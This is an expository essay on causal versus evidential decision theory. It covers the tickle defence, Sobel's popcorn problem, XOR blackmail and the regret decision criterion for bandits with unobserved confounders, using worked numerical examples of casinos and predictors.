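A lesion might also change Susan's decision rule. If carriers tended to reason causally and non-carriers evidentially, although their beliefs and desires were the same, Susan's metatickle would give her no evidence about whether she is a carrier. But her conclusion would be evidence, because it would show which way she had reasoned.

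Eells assumed that the agent would think this influence too small to matter. In the smoking example, if non-carriers with the urge smoke with probability 0.8, the evidential formula favours smoking as long as the probability for carriers is below about 0.87. A modest effect on Susan's reasoning would therefore not change the recommendation. Newcomb's problem leaves almost no room for such an effect, because the tolerable difference there is only 0.001.

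The defender might instead include the decision rule in the metatickle. An agent who knows her beliefs, her desires and the rule she applies to them knows everything that a lesion could influence before she decides. But she can also work out what she will do, so the options she will reject have probability zero. The evidential formula scores an option by conditioning on taking it, which is undefined when that probability is zero. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an evidential agent who is certain to take $1 "literally cannot imagine taking $100", and they credit the point to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who made it in 1977. The defence therefore needs an agent who knows her own reasoning well but still gives some small probability to the options she expects to reject. That probability has to come from slips that are uncorrelated with the hidden state.

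### Sobel's popcorn problem

In his own objection, Sobel grants everything Eells says about self-knowledge and slips. In his example, a man at the cinema wants popcorn but has decided not to go and look for it, because he is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too fast for anyone to notice, if and only if popcorn is available. He thinks he is very suggestible, and is nearly sure that he will change his mind and go only if the signal influences him.

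Sobel describes the outcomes in words, from very good (going when there is popcorn) to very bad (going when there is none). Suppose these two are worth +10 and −10, and staying in his seat is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is not. Suppose also that there is popcorn on 50 evenings in 1,000, and that he goes on 48 of those 50 and on 2 of the other 950. He then goes on 50 evenings and stays on 950, so the probability of popcorn is 48/50 = 0.96 if he goes and 2/950 ≈ 0.002 if he stays.

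| | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential score | 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 = 9.2 | about 0 |
| Causal score | 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 10 = −9.0 | 0.05 × (−2) = −0.1 |

Staying is plainly sensible for someone who is 95% sure that there is no popcorn. But the evidential formula favours going, so a man who follows it begins to lean that way. He takes this leaning into account, as Eells recommends, and becomes more confident that there is popcorn, because going is a sign of it. That strengthens the leaning. Eventually he is nearly sure both that he will go and that there is popcorn, so neither act would be further evidence about it. Eells's independence condition then holds, and both formulas favour going. The stall is closed, but he goes because his own deliberation has convinced him that there is popcorn.

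A defender can reply that the man has misread his leaning. He began with no wish to get up, which suggested that there was no signal. His later leaning came from his own arithmetic, and if he knows this, he should not treat it as evidence of the signal. The probability of popcorn then stays low and going scores about −9, so he remains in his seat. The reply seems right for the version with the flashing word. Sobel also mentions a version in which the manager is a very reliable predictor who stocks popcorn according to whether he expects customers to come for it. The manager could foresee the man's arithmetic as well, so the leaning remains evidence about whether there is popcorn, even if the man knows where it came from.

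### XOR blackmail

The problems so far involve either a hidden state that influences the agent or a predictor who has studied the agent. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) devised a different kind of case specifically to escape Eells's defence. Yudkowsky and Soares give a simpler version, which they call XOR blackmail (in logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two").

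A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who is never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay if she received a letter from him asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

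If she pays, it follows that there are no termites, and if she refuses, it follows that there are. Her evidential scores are therefore −1,000 for paying and −1,000,000 for refusing, so she pays. According to the causal formula, paying leaves the probability of termites unchanged and costs $1,000, so she should refuse.

Owners who are disposed to pay lose more on average than owners who are disposed to refuse. Suppose that one house in a hundred has termites. Of 100 owners who would pay, 99 have sound houses, receive the letter and pay a total of $99,000, while the other owner still has termites. Of 100 owners who would refuse, only the one with termites receives the letter, and nobody pays. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, a trading program faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer demands $100 million. A program that pays loses $100.2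 million on average, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the tickle defence does not help "in the slightest", because the evidential agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge. With an infallible predictor, they are right. Before the letter arrives, her willingness to pay and the state of her house are independent, and no hidden cause connects them. The letter connects them, because it comes only when the two match in a certain way. If T is a full description of her beliefs and desires, then

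P(termites | letter, T, pay) = 0 and P(termites | letter, T, refuse) = 1

whatever T contains. They also claim that ratification would not help. An option is *ratifiable* if it still looks at least as good as its rivals on the supposition that one has decided on it. Supposing that she has decided to pay, actually refusing would still mean termites, so paying passes this test.

Both claims depend on the predictor foreseeing the final act, including any last-minute change of mind. If the predictor can detect only her inclination when she reads the letter, then knowing that inclination gives her reason to refuse either way. If she is inclined to pay, the letter means that the house is sound, and she can refuse and keep her $1,000. If she is inclined to refuse, the letter means termites, and paying would only add to the loss. Similarly, if the predictor foresees her decision but not a slip in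 carrying it out, paying is no longer ratifiable, since someone who had decided to pay would do better if she slipped and didn't pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares call it a trivial exercise to replace the infallible predictor with a fallible one. But the result depends on how the predictor errs, and quite a small sensitivity to the final act restores the problem. Suppose that one house in a hundred still has termites, and that when a woman feels inclined to pay, the predictor forecasts payment with probability 0.99 if she does pay and 0.90 if she changes her mind. Given the letter, the probability of termites is then about 0.0001 if she pays and 0.0011 if she refuses. The expected value is about −$1,102 for paying and −$1,121 for refusing, so the evidential agent pays, by a margin of $19.

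*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a case without an expert predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, a light flashes twice in his cell, and his captors erase his memory between the flashes. If the coin landed tails, each light is red with probability 0.9 and otherwise green. If it landed heads, the probabilities are reversed. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. He now sees a red light, and he is certain that he would decide the same way whenever he saw one.

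Suppose there are 500 Johns whose coins landed tails and 500 whose coins landed heads. If they never pay, they see 900 red lights after tails and 100 after heads, so the probability of torture given a red light is 0.9. If they always pay, they see 945 after tails and 145 after heads, and the probability falls to 945 / 1,090 = 0.867. The captors torture 500 men in both cases. Some philosophers would dispute using such counts when John could have the same experience twice, so Isaacs and Levinstein add a variant in which one light is bright and the other dim. They argue that all the major views then yield these probabilities. According to the evidential formula, John should pay, but his dollar only makes a red light weaker evidence of torture.

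They say the tickle defence does not work in this case, because what matters is the choice John actually makes, not any feeling that precedes it. This follows from the stipulation that his choices always match. If he thought they matched only because he had the same first impulse each time, noticing the impulse would remove the evidence. They also admit that requiring choices to be ratifiable would plausibly change the evidential verdict, but they reject the requirement for other reasons, including that it sometimes rules out every option.

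### What evidentialists still use the defence for

Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of evidential decision theory, relies on the tickle defence for diseases but does not expect it to settle everything. He discusses it in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), directly after the medical cases in a chapter on realistic problems. According to a blog post on that chapter, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, he endorses it as a reply to the smoking lesion. He claims only that it works for conditions that plausibly affect what people do through their wants and beliefs.

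Ahmed does not try to explain away every conflict this way. If two people in a prisoner's dilemma reason alike as well as wanting similar things, each one's final choice can be evidence about the other's even after both have examined their motives. He accepts that the evidential theory recommends cooperating in such cases, and argues that the recommendation is correct.

An evidentialist who takes this position still has to respond to the blackmail case. They could answer that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, though people who would pay receive far more letters. Demski points to a different response, in which the evidentialist chooses a policy before any letter arrives. They would then choose to refuse, since among 100 owners a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 in total and a policy of paying costs $1,099,000. With the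 same change, John would keep his dollar, because before any light flashes his chance of torture is one half under either policy. In both cases the agent does better by not acting on something it has learned, whereas the tickle defence has the agent take more of its evidence into account.

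## How does one choose by comparing an inclination with its alternative?

Susan's urge to smoke gave her no causal reason to abstain, but an urge can change the choice when the better option depends on the hidden state behind it. Suppose a gambler feels drawn to one of two slot machines, and whatever attracts him also affects how often each machine pays. His inclination is evidence about which machine he should play, and it may count against the one he is drawn to.

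Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, proposed the regret decision criterion as a way to use such clues. They were writing about bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among several options and has to learn from the results how well each one pays. A player who is inclined to take option x should take the option a with the highest value of

E[Y_a | X=x]

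When there are two options, the player compares what he would get on average by following his inclination with what he would get by going against it. The name refers to regret because he asks, before acting, whether he would have done better by choosing the other option.

### From looking back to looking ahead

Statisticians already used averages of this kind to look back at choices. *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) describes a patient who accepted a painful dose of serum and now wonders how he would have fared on a lower one. He needs to know how people who accepted the high dose would have done on the low one, because they may have needs that make them react to it differently from the average patient.

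The *effect of treatment on the treated* is the difference an option makes among those who would choose it of their own accord:

E[Y_x | X=x] − E[Y_a | X=x]

Some authors, including Bareinboim and colleagues, use the name for the second average alone. If the difference is negative, the people who chose x would have done better on average with a.

The patient asks his question too late to act on the answer. Bareinboim and colleagues ask it about someone who is only about to choose x. They group him with the people who chose x, because the same factors that led those people to choose it are now inclining him to do the same. They then use what the others would have gained by choosing differently to estimate what he can still gain.

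### The greedy casino

In their main example, a casino has studied its customers and found that two things settle which of its two new machines a gambler will play. One is whether he is drunk, and the other is whether the machines' lights are blinking. Write D = 1 if he is drunk and B = 1 if the lights are blinking, with 0 otherwise. His natural choice is

X = D ⊕ B

where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which equals 1 when exactly one of D and B is 1. He plays machine 1 if X = 0 and machine 2 if X = 1. Half of the gamblers are drunk, the lights blink half of the time, and the two are independent, so each combination has probability 1/4. The gamblers don't know about any of this, and a gambler trying to improve his play can neither observe the two factors nor change them.

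The machines have sensors that detect drunkenness, and the casino sets the chances of winning accordingly:

| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Steady | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Steady | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In every row, the machine the gambler likes is the worse one. Those who are inclined to play machine 1 are equally likely to be in the top row or the bottom row, so their average chances are

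Following: (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15

Going against: (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45

The two middle rows give the same figures for people inclined to play machine 2. Under the regret decision criterion, every gambler therefore plays the machine he was not going to play, which triples his chance of winning to 45%. Somebody who could see both the drunkenness and the lights would also win 45% of the time, so in this example knowing the inclination is as useful as knowing the hidden facts.

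The law in this story requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor and send each to a machine at random. Machine 1 then pays out with an average probability of (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30, and so does machine 2. The casino passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win 15% of the time.

### Why watching and randomising each fall short

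A gambler might try to find the better machine from records of what other customers won. Customers win 15% of the time on either machine, so the records give him no reason to prefer one. They also can't include what he most needs to know, which is how each customer would have done on the other machine. For a gambler inclined to play machine 1, the records show a 15% chance of winning there but are consistent with any chance on machine 2.

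The inspectors' results also favour neither machine, since each pays 30%. These averages mix people who would have chosen the machine anyway with people who would not. The results would be the same whether inclinations had nothing to do with payouts, in which case switching would gain nothing, or gamblers had a good instinct for machines and won 45% by following it and 15% by going against it.

Standard bandit algorithms have the same difficulty as the inspectors, because they try out the options without considering what the player was inclined to do. Bareinboim and colleagues tested several of them on the casino example, and none did better than tossing a coin.

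### Combining the two

With two options, the gambler can get the missing number by combining the records with the trial. Write M1 and M2 for the machines. The trial average for machine 2 is a weighted average over people with each inclination:

E[Y | do(M2)] = P(X=M1) · E[Y_M2 | X=M1] + P(X=M2) · E[Y_M2 | X=M2]

The last average is already in the records. Someone who was going to play machine 2 anyway wins as often when an inspector sends him there, so E[Y_M2 | X=M2] equals E[Y | X=M2], which is 0.15. Causal-inference researchers call this principle *consistency*. The only unknown left is how machine 2 would pay the people inclined to play machine 1:

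E[Y_M2 | X=M1] = (E[Y | do(M2)] − P(X=M2) · E[Y | X=M2]) / P(X=M1)

= (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.45

which agrees with the payout table, although the calculation makes no use of drunkenness or lights.

Pearl (2010), in *The Curse of Free-will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret*, explains the same step by counting people. Suppose the inspectors send 1,000 gamblers to machine 2 and 300 of them win. About 500 were going there anyway, and 15% of these, or 75, win. The other 225 winners must come from the 500 whom the inspectors diverted from machine 1, so 45% of the diverted gamblers win. The reasoning works however the inclinations arise, provided that the gamblers in the records and those in the trial come from the same population.

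Bareinboim and colleagues have another version of the casino, which they call "paradoxical switching". Gamblers have the same inclinations as before but the payouts differ, and this time the averages do favour one machine over the other:

| Average chance of winning | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamblers who chose the machine | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Gamblers sent to it at random | 0.35 | 0.375 |
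| What it would pay those inclined to play machine 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| What it would pay those inclined to play machine 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Customers win much more often on machine 1, but machine 2 does slightly better in the randomised trial, so the average-effect rule, which ignores inclination, recommends machine 2 to everyone. Under the regret decision criterion, each gambler should play the machine they are not inclined to play. Gamblers win 27.5% of the time if they all follow their inclinations, 37.5% under the average-effect rule and 45% under the regret decision criterion.

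Inclinations that reveal something about the hidden state don't always change the best choice. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic where doctors give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else. In one setting of their model, A would cure 40% of patients in a randomised trial and B only 20%, but B looks better in the clinic, where 25% of the patients on B recover and none of those on A do. The oldest patients would not recover on either treatment, while half of the others would recover on A. Knowing what the doctor was about to prescribe changes a patient's forecast a great deal, but A is at least as good as B for both groups, so the average-effect rule also gives the right advice.

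### Randomising among people with the same inclination

An experimenter can also measure the missing average directly instead of deriving it from the binary formula. Bareinboim and colleagues suggest interrupting people just before they act and noting what they were about to do. The experimenter then assigns each person an option at random and compares results only among people who had the same intention. If 1,000 gamblers are about to play machine 1 and coin flips assign half of them to each machine, about 75 will win on machine 1 and about 225 on machine 2.

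This works because the coin has no connection with the hidden state. Let s be that state, here the drunkenness and the lights. Among people inclined to x, the states have probabilities P(s | X=x), and tossing a coin within the group leaves these probabilities the same for each option. The average result for those assigned to a is therefore

Σ_s P(s | X=x) · E[Y | s, a] = E[Y_a | X=x]

which is the quantity in the rule. An ordinary trial replaces P(s | X=x) with P(s), because it pools people with different inclinations.

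The idea has a precedent in Shpitser and Pearl's work. They thought it unclear how to design an experiment to estimate such quantities, so they looked for ways to calculate them from other data. To do this, they added to the causal graph a copy of the act with the same causes but no effects. This copy is in effect the inclination, and the experiment is to record it before setting the act.

If the hidden factors are recorded, an analyst may be able to skip the experiment. For each combination of factors, the analyst would look up how well each option did and weight the results by how common the combination is among people inclined to x. The casino's records would not be enough even if they included drunkenness and lights. Every sober customer who sees steady lights plays machine 1, so there are no results for such people on machine 2.

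### The 2015 simulations

Bareinboim and colleagues tested the rule on simulated gamblers who did not know the payouts at the start. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 1,000 plays each. All the gamblers used Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks an option more often the more likely it is, given the results so far, to be the best. One gambler ignored its inclination. Another kept separate results for each inclination. A third, which Bareinboim and colleagues proposed, also kept separate results, but it started with the win rates of ordinary customers and gave extra weight to whichever option was ahead.

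The authors measured how many wins each player lost on average compared with one who could see the drunkenness and the lights:

| | Greedy casino | Paradoxical switching |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Keeps separate results for each inclination | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Also starts with customers' win rates | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The first player can win at most 30% of its plays in the greedy casino, where 45% is possible, so one would expect it to fall about 150 wins short over 1,000 plays, which is roughly what happens. Most of the improvement comes from keeping separate results for each inclination. The head start adds about ten wins, which is less than the usual variation between single runs but clear over a thousand runs.

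In the published NIPS reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, one referee objected that the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, in which the player sees some relevant fact before each choice, and asked why only the proposed method had used the customers' win rates. The authors agreed that existing methods can succeed if they treat the player's intention as the relevant fact, and called this the essence of their proposal. They said their new contributions were the distinction between the intended and the executed act and the use of other people's results to speed up learning.

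Another referee complained that the payoffs suited the method too well. In the greedy casino, a player could relabel the options as "follow my intuition" and "do the opposite" and quickly learn to do the opposite. The same referee asked what would happen if the inclination were irrelevant. In that case E[Y_a | X=x] equals E[Y_a], and the rule leads to the same choice as the average-effect rule. But a player who keeps separate results for each inclination takes longer to learn which option is best, because with k options there are k² averages to estimate instead of k.

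### More than two options

In *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017) give the casino four machines. Each combination of drunkenness and lights now attracts gamblers to a different machine, so a gambler's inclination reveals the hidden state completely.

| Inclined to play | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays | Machine 3 pays | Machine 4 pays |
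|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Machine 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Machine 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Machine 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Gamblers win 20% of the time when they follow their inclinations and 40% when they play a random machine. By the regret decision criterion, each gambler should instead play the machine after the one they are inclined to play, or machine 1 if they are inclined to play machine 4. They would then win 60% of the time.

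The binary formula cannot find this pattern. For machine 2, the records and the trial show that

0.40 = 0.25 × (0.20 + the three unknown averages)

so the unknown averages add up to 1.40, but nothing determines them individually. A gambler could work out that people who leave their preferred machine for a random one of the other three win about 47% of the time. He could not work out which machine to go to.

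Forney and colleagues prove that randomising among people with the same intention measures these averages for any number of options. Of the sixteen numbers in the table, the records already give the four for gamblers who follow their inclinations, and the trial gives one equation for each machine. If both sources are large enough to be exact, the player has to find only eight more by experiment.

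In 1,000 simulated runs of 3,000 plays each in the four-machine casino, a player that used its inclination and the customers' records won about 65 fewer plays per run than one that knew everything. When it also used the trial results, it won about 42 fewer. A player that ignores its inclination cannot win more than 40% of its plays on average, so it would win about 600 fewer.

### Which counterfactual quantities can an experimenter sample?

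These experiments measure how people would have done with an option they were not going to take, which many statisticians thought was impossible to measure. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) asked how far the method extends. They call a distribution *realizable* if an experimenter can draw samples from it by some sequence of physical actions. Their main assumption is that a person can go through each causal process only once, so a patient who has taken a drug cannot return to the same moment and not take it.

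An experimenter who can record a person's inclination before assigning an option can observe that inclination together with the option's result, but can never observe the same person's results under two different options. In the casino, an experimenter can find that gamblers inclined to play machine 1 would win 15% of the time there and 45% on machine 2. The share who would win on both machines could be anywhere from 0% to 15%, and no experiment can narrow that range. This doesn't affect the regret decision criterion, which uses only the averages for each machine.

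Raghavan and Bareinboim also show that an agent can sometimes improve on the rule by collecting more evidence before acting. In their invented example, a woman wants to stay within a daily limit on social media, while the platform exploits her hidden preferences to keep her online. Each evening she feels like using either her phone or her computer. She keeps to her limit on 65% of days if she follows her inclination, 70% if she picks a device at random, and 75% if she applies the regret decision criterion.

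She can reach 80% by first logging in on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisements appear, and then deciding which device to use for the evening. The advertisements are a further clue to the hidden factors, and she chooses the device that does best given both her inclination and what she saw. The paper proves that no realizable strategy does better in a class of problems with this structure. Unlike the original rule, this method requires her to know the structure of the problem.

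Later work builds on this result. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) determine which other counterfactual quantities one can calculate from those that experimenters can sample. They prove that some cannot be calculated exactly, and derive bounds for these. *Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2026) adds realizable counterfactual actions to the options that a learning agent can try. The paper with the clinic cautions that a counterfactual may be mathematically well defined even though no experiment can produce it.

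### What the rule assumes

The referee who raised contextual bandits also thought it a strong assumption that a player's intention can be measured before he acts. The authors replied that in many settings it is enough to interrupt the player. They added that with two options the formula doesn't require a record of intentions, because it uses only what other people actually did. But the player must still recognise his own inclination to apply the result.

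Mistakes about one's inclination reduce the benefit. Suppose a gambler in the original casino identifies his inclination correctly 90% of the time, and his errors don't depend on drink or lights. If he goes against what he takes to be his inclination, he wins 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 42% of the time. In the paradoxical version, if his accuracy is below about 57%, machine 2 is the better choice whatever he believes about his inclination, so he should choose it, as the average-effect rule recommends.

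An experimenter who randomises among people with the same *reported* inclination will find the correct figure, 42%, because the data already include the errors. The binary formula gives 45% because it uses what people really chose. Both figures lead to the same choice here, but in a closer case the formula could favour the wrong option.

Recording the inclination must also leave the hidden confounder unchanged. Suppose the interruption is so startling that every drunk gambler sobers up before playing. Of the people inclined to play machine 1, half were already sober and face steady lights, so machine 2 is better for them, with a payout rate of 50% against 10%. The other half were drunk and face blinking lights, and now that they are sober, machine 1 is better for them by the same margin. Both machines therefore pay this group 30% on average, and switching no longer helps.

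The payouts have to stay the same too. If the casino noticed that customers had begun to pause and change machines, it could swap the two payout columns. Switching would then win 15% of the time and following one's inclination 45%, and a gambler relying on the old figures would make the worse choice every time.

Finally, the gambler's inclination must have arisen in the same way as those in the data. Someone who has studied the casino's figures may feel drawn to machine 2 only because he has worked out that people who like machine 1 should switch. Drink and lights did not produce this new inclination, so the 15% figure for people inclined to play machine 2 does not apply to him. Pearl similarly argues that a student choosing between two schools may no longer resemble the students in the data once he takes the data seriously. The rule should use the inclination the gambler had before he began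 to calculate.

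## Is an agent that updates on its inclination reasoning causally or evidentially?

The regret decision criterion has an evidential and a causal side. To find out which theory a gambler using it follows, we can write each theory's formula for an agent that already knows its inclination and compare both formulas with the criterion.

### The formulas once the inclination is known

Let i be the agent's inclination and a an option it might finally take. The causal formula weights each dependency hypothesis K by the agent's current probability, which is P(K | i) once the agent has noticed the inclination:

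U(a | i) = Σ_K P(K | i) · u(K, a)

Suppose that K fixes what every option would yield, and that the agent cares only about the yield. Then u(K, a) is the value of Y_a when K is true, and the sum is the average of Y_a among people with inclination i:

Σ_K P(K | i) · u(K, a) = E[Y_a | X=i]

The right-hand side is the quantity the regret decision criterion maximises. If K fixes only the chances of the yields, u(K, a) is the average yield under those chances, and the equation still holds provided the inclination gives no further information about an option's yield once K is known.

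The evidential formula also takes account of the final choice:

V(a | i) = Σ_K P(K | a, i) · u(K, a)

Subtracting one from the other gives

V(a | i) − U(a | i) = Σ_K [P(K | a, i) − P(K | i)] · u(K, a)

If K is independent of the final choice given the inclination, every bracket is zero, and the two values are equal whatever the agent's utilities are. The converse holds too. Suppose that, given i, taking a changes the probability of some hypothesis K*. Imagine an agent who gets 1 from a if K* is true and 0 otherwise. Its evidential value for a is P(K* | a, i) and its causal value is P(K* | i), and these differ. So the theories assign the same values for every utility function exactly when

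P(K | a, i) = P(K | i) for every K and a

which is the screening-off claim of the tickle defence, with the inclination as the tickle. Two agents can still make the same choice when the claim is slightly false, as Susan's case showed, but they can't be sure of it without knowing the stakes.

Averaging the causal values over all inclinations gives the average-effect rule:

Σ_i P(i) · E[Y_a | X=i] = E[Y_a] = Σ_K P(K) · u(K, a)

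E[Y_a] is E[Y | do(a)], the average result of assigning a at random. The average-effect rule is therefore causal decision theory for someone who has not yet learned their inclination. Bareinboim and colleagues introduced the regret decision criterion to replace this rule. A causal decision theorist would say that both rules use the same formula, the average-effect rule before the agent learns their inclination and the regret decision criterion after.

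### Joyce's two principles

James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, holds its followers to two principles. According to *Current Evaluation*, you should rate your options at any moment by their causal expected utility, using your probabilities at that moment. According to *Full Information*, you should act on these ratings only if the beliefs behind them are based on all the evidence that is freely available and relevant to what your options are likely to cause.

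Joyce's example is blackjack, in which players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. Suppose a player holds a ten and a six from a single pack. Of the 50 cards she has not seen, 30 would take her over 21, so drawing would ruin her hand with probability 0.6, and she rates standing above drawing. Twelve other cards are lying face up on the table, but she hasn't looked at them. If all twelve are sixes or higher, only 18 of the remaining 38 cards would ruin her hand, and the probability falls to 0.47. Under Current Evaluation, she rates standing higher until she looks. But that rating does not permit her to stand, because Full Information requires her to look first.

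An inclination can be evidence, just as the cards on the table are in a card game. Noticing it usually takes no effort, and it may indicate what the options would bring about. Joyce concludes that the causal theory requires, rather than merely allows, agents to pay attention to their own inclinations in such cases. He relies on this in his answer to Murder Lesion, a supposed counterexample in which readiness to shoot is a sign of bad aim.

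By Joyce's standard, a gambler who ignores an obvious urge and follows the average-effect rule has rated the machines correctly given his beliefs. His mistake is to act on beliefs that leave out a relevant and readily available fact. Susan would make no serious mistake by ignoring her craving, since smoking is better by 10 under every dependency hypothesis.

### The inclination as an ordinary observation

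In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) write that causal decision theorists maximise E[U | do(a), Obs] and evidential decision theorists maximise E[U | a, Obs]. Here U is utility, a is the action, and Obs is whatever the agent has observed, which can include its own inclination.

To enter an inclination as an observation, we give it a variable of its own, I, and let A be the final choice. Then

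E[Y_a | I=i] = E[Y | do(A=a), I=i]

The step is valid because the inclination comes before the final choice, so setting A cannot change I. The same people have inclination i whether or not anybody then sets their choice. On the right-hand side, the inclination is a measured fact about the person, like age or blood pressure, and the rule is the ordinary one of giving each type of person the treatment that works best for them.

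Once the agent has updated on its inclination, the formulas of causal and evidential decision theory differ only in the "do" operator. In the causal graph, a final choice can be evidence about the hidden state through a path that runs from the choice back through the inclination to the hidden state. Observing the inclination blocks this path. MacDermott and colleagues find the same effect in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The player can see whether the million is there, so the choice gives no further evidence about it, and both theories recommend taking both boxes. An inclination is much weaker evidence than the visible contents of a box, but observing it blocks the path just as completely if every route from the hidden state to the choice runs through it.

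Conditioning on an inclination can mislead if the inclination is an effect of the choice. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be born underweight. Either smoking or a genetic condition could cause this, and the baby's prospects are better if the cause is smoking. If she then takes up smoking, the genetic condition becomes less likely to be the explanation, so her choice is good news about the baby's genes even if she makes it freely. The oracle's evidence links her choice to the baby's genes because both can affect birthweight. A similar problem could arise if the gambler tried to recall his inclination after playing. If people who play machine 2 tend to remember having wanted it all along, the remembered inclination is partly an effect of the choice, and averages grouped by it would be misleading.

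### Options the agent is certain not to take

The evidential formula is undefined for options of zero probability, so an agent that is certain to follow its inclination cannot use it to evaluate going against that inclination. An agent that is certain to follow the regret decision criterion has the same problem with whichever option the criterion rejects. The causal formula avoids this problem because P(K | i) is defined whenever the inclination has a positive probability.

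The usual fix is to assume a small chance of error. Wells does this in *Evidence and Rationalization* by giving irrational acts a negligible positive probability. The formula is then defined, but its value depends on who makes the errors.

Take the kitten that is harmless to pet. Suppose that petting it is worth 2, that having the parasite costs 10, and that half of the people who feel the urge have the parasite. Of 10,000 people with the urge, 9,990 pet the kitten and 10 draw back. The evidential value of petting is about 2 − 5 = −3. The value of drawing back depends on those ten people:

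| Infected among the ten who draw back | Value of drawing back | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Drawing back |
| 5 | −5 | Petting |
| 9 | −9 | Petting |

The table would be the same if ten people in a million drew back. The evidential verdict depends on what the exceptions are like, however rare they are. The causal formula uses the same probability of infection, one half, for both options and favours petting by 2.

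The evidential agent therefore needs exceptions that are independent of the hidden state:

P(a | i, K) = P(a | i) > 0

The coin tosses in the experiment designed by Bareinboim and colleagues meet this condition. Their method, "intention-specific randomization", makes E[Y | A=a, I=i] equal to E[Y | do(a), I=i] within a group of people with the same intention. An evidential agent will agree with a causal agent if it thinks that only something like a coin toss could make it depart from its inclination, but not if it thinks that healthy people find it easier to draw back. The agent may have little evidence about which is true, since it may never have departed from its inclination in such a situation.

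### Choices as interventions

Some philosophers think that causal and evidential decision theory can both use the evidential formula if they describe the options differently. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek proposed that the dispute over Newcomb's problem depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. In a causal graph, an *intervention* is a cause from outside the system that sets the act independently of its usual causes.

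In *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz compares an intervention with assigning people a treatment in an experiment. One-boxing is evidence that the million is there, but *intervening* to take one box is not, so an agent who regards its choice as an intervention takes both boxes. Hitchcock extended the proposal to treat choices as interventions in his 2016 paper *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*.

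Schwarz doubts that real choices are interventions in the technical sense. An agent that notices its inclination and then steps back from it does seem to fit this picture, with the inclination as the usual cause of the act and reflection as the outside influence. But an earlier disposition may fully determine what a player does, and the predictor may err only because it has poor evidence about the disposition. The player then faces a decision without any outside cause. Schwarz adds that robots face decisions too, and almost nobody thinks they have the sort of free will the proposal would need. Where outside causes exist, they may be random electrical fluctuations in the player's muscles. These would make the act independent of the disposition, but the player can't control them, and it would be odd to judge an option by supposing that a twitch had caused it.

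There is also a problem about uncertainty, which Stern raised and Schwarz works through. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses about the chances. On one, both the intervention and a good outcome have chance 0.9, and on the other, both have chance 0.1. The intervention and the outcome are independent on each hypothesis. The agent's probability for a good outcome is 0.5. On the supposition of the intervention, the probability of the more favourable hypothesis rises to 0.9, and the probability of a good outcome becomes

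0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The intervention is good news about the outcome but does not cause it, so an agent that conditions on interventions can still make the kind of choice causal theorists object to.

In 2017, Stern proposed to avoid this by applying the formula within each hypothesis and then averaging with the agent's unconditional probabilities. Schwarz writes the result as

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_o P(o | do(a), K) · u(o)

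where each K is a causal model and each o an outcome. This is *interventionist decision theory*. Schwarz argues that it amounts to the causal theory of Lewis and Skyrms. If each K already settles whether the million is in the box, one can drop the "do" and still get the recommendation to take both. For an agent that has noticed its inclination, P(K) becomes P(K | i), and the formula is the one this section began with.

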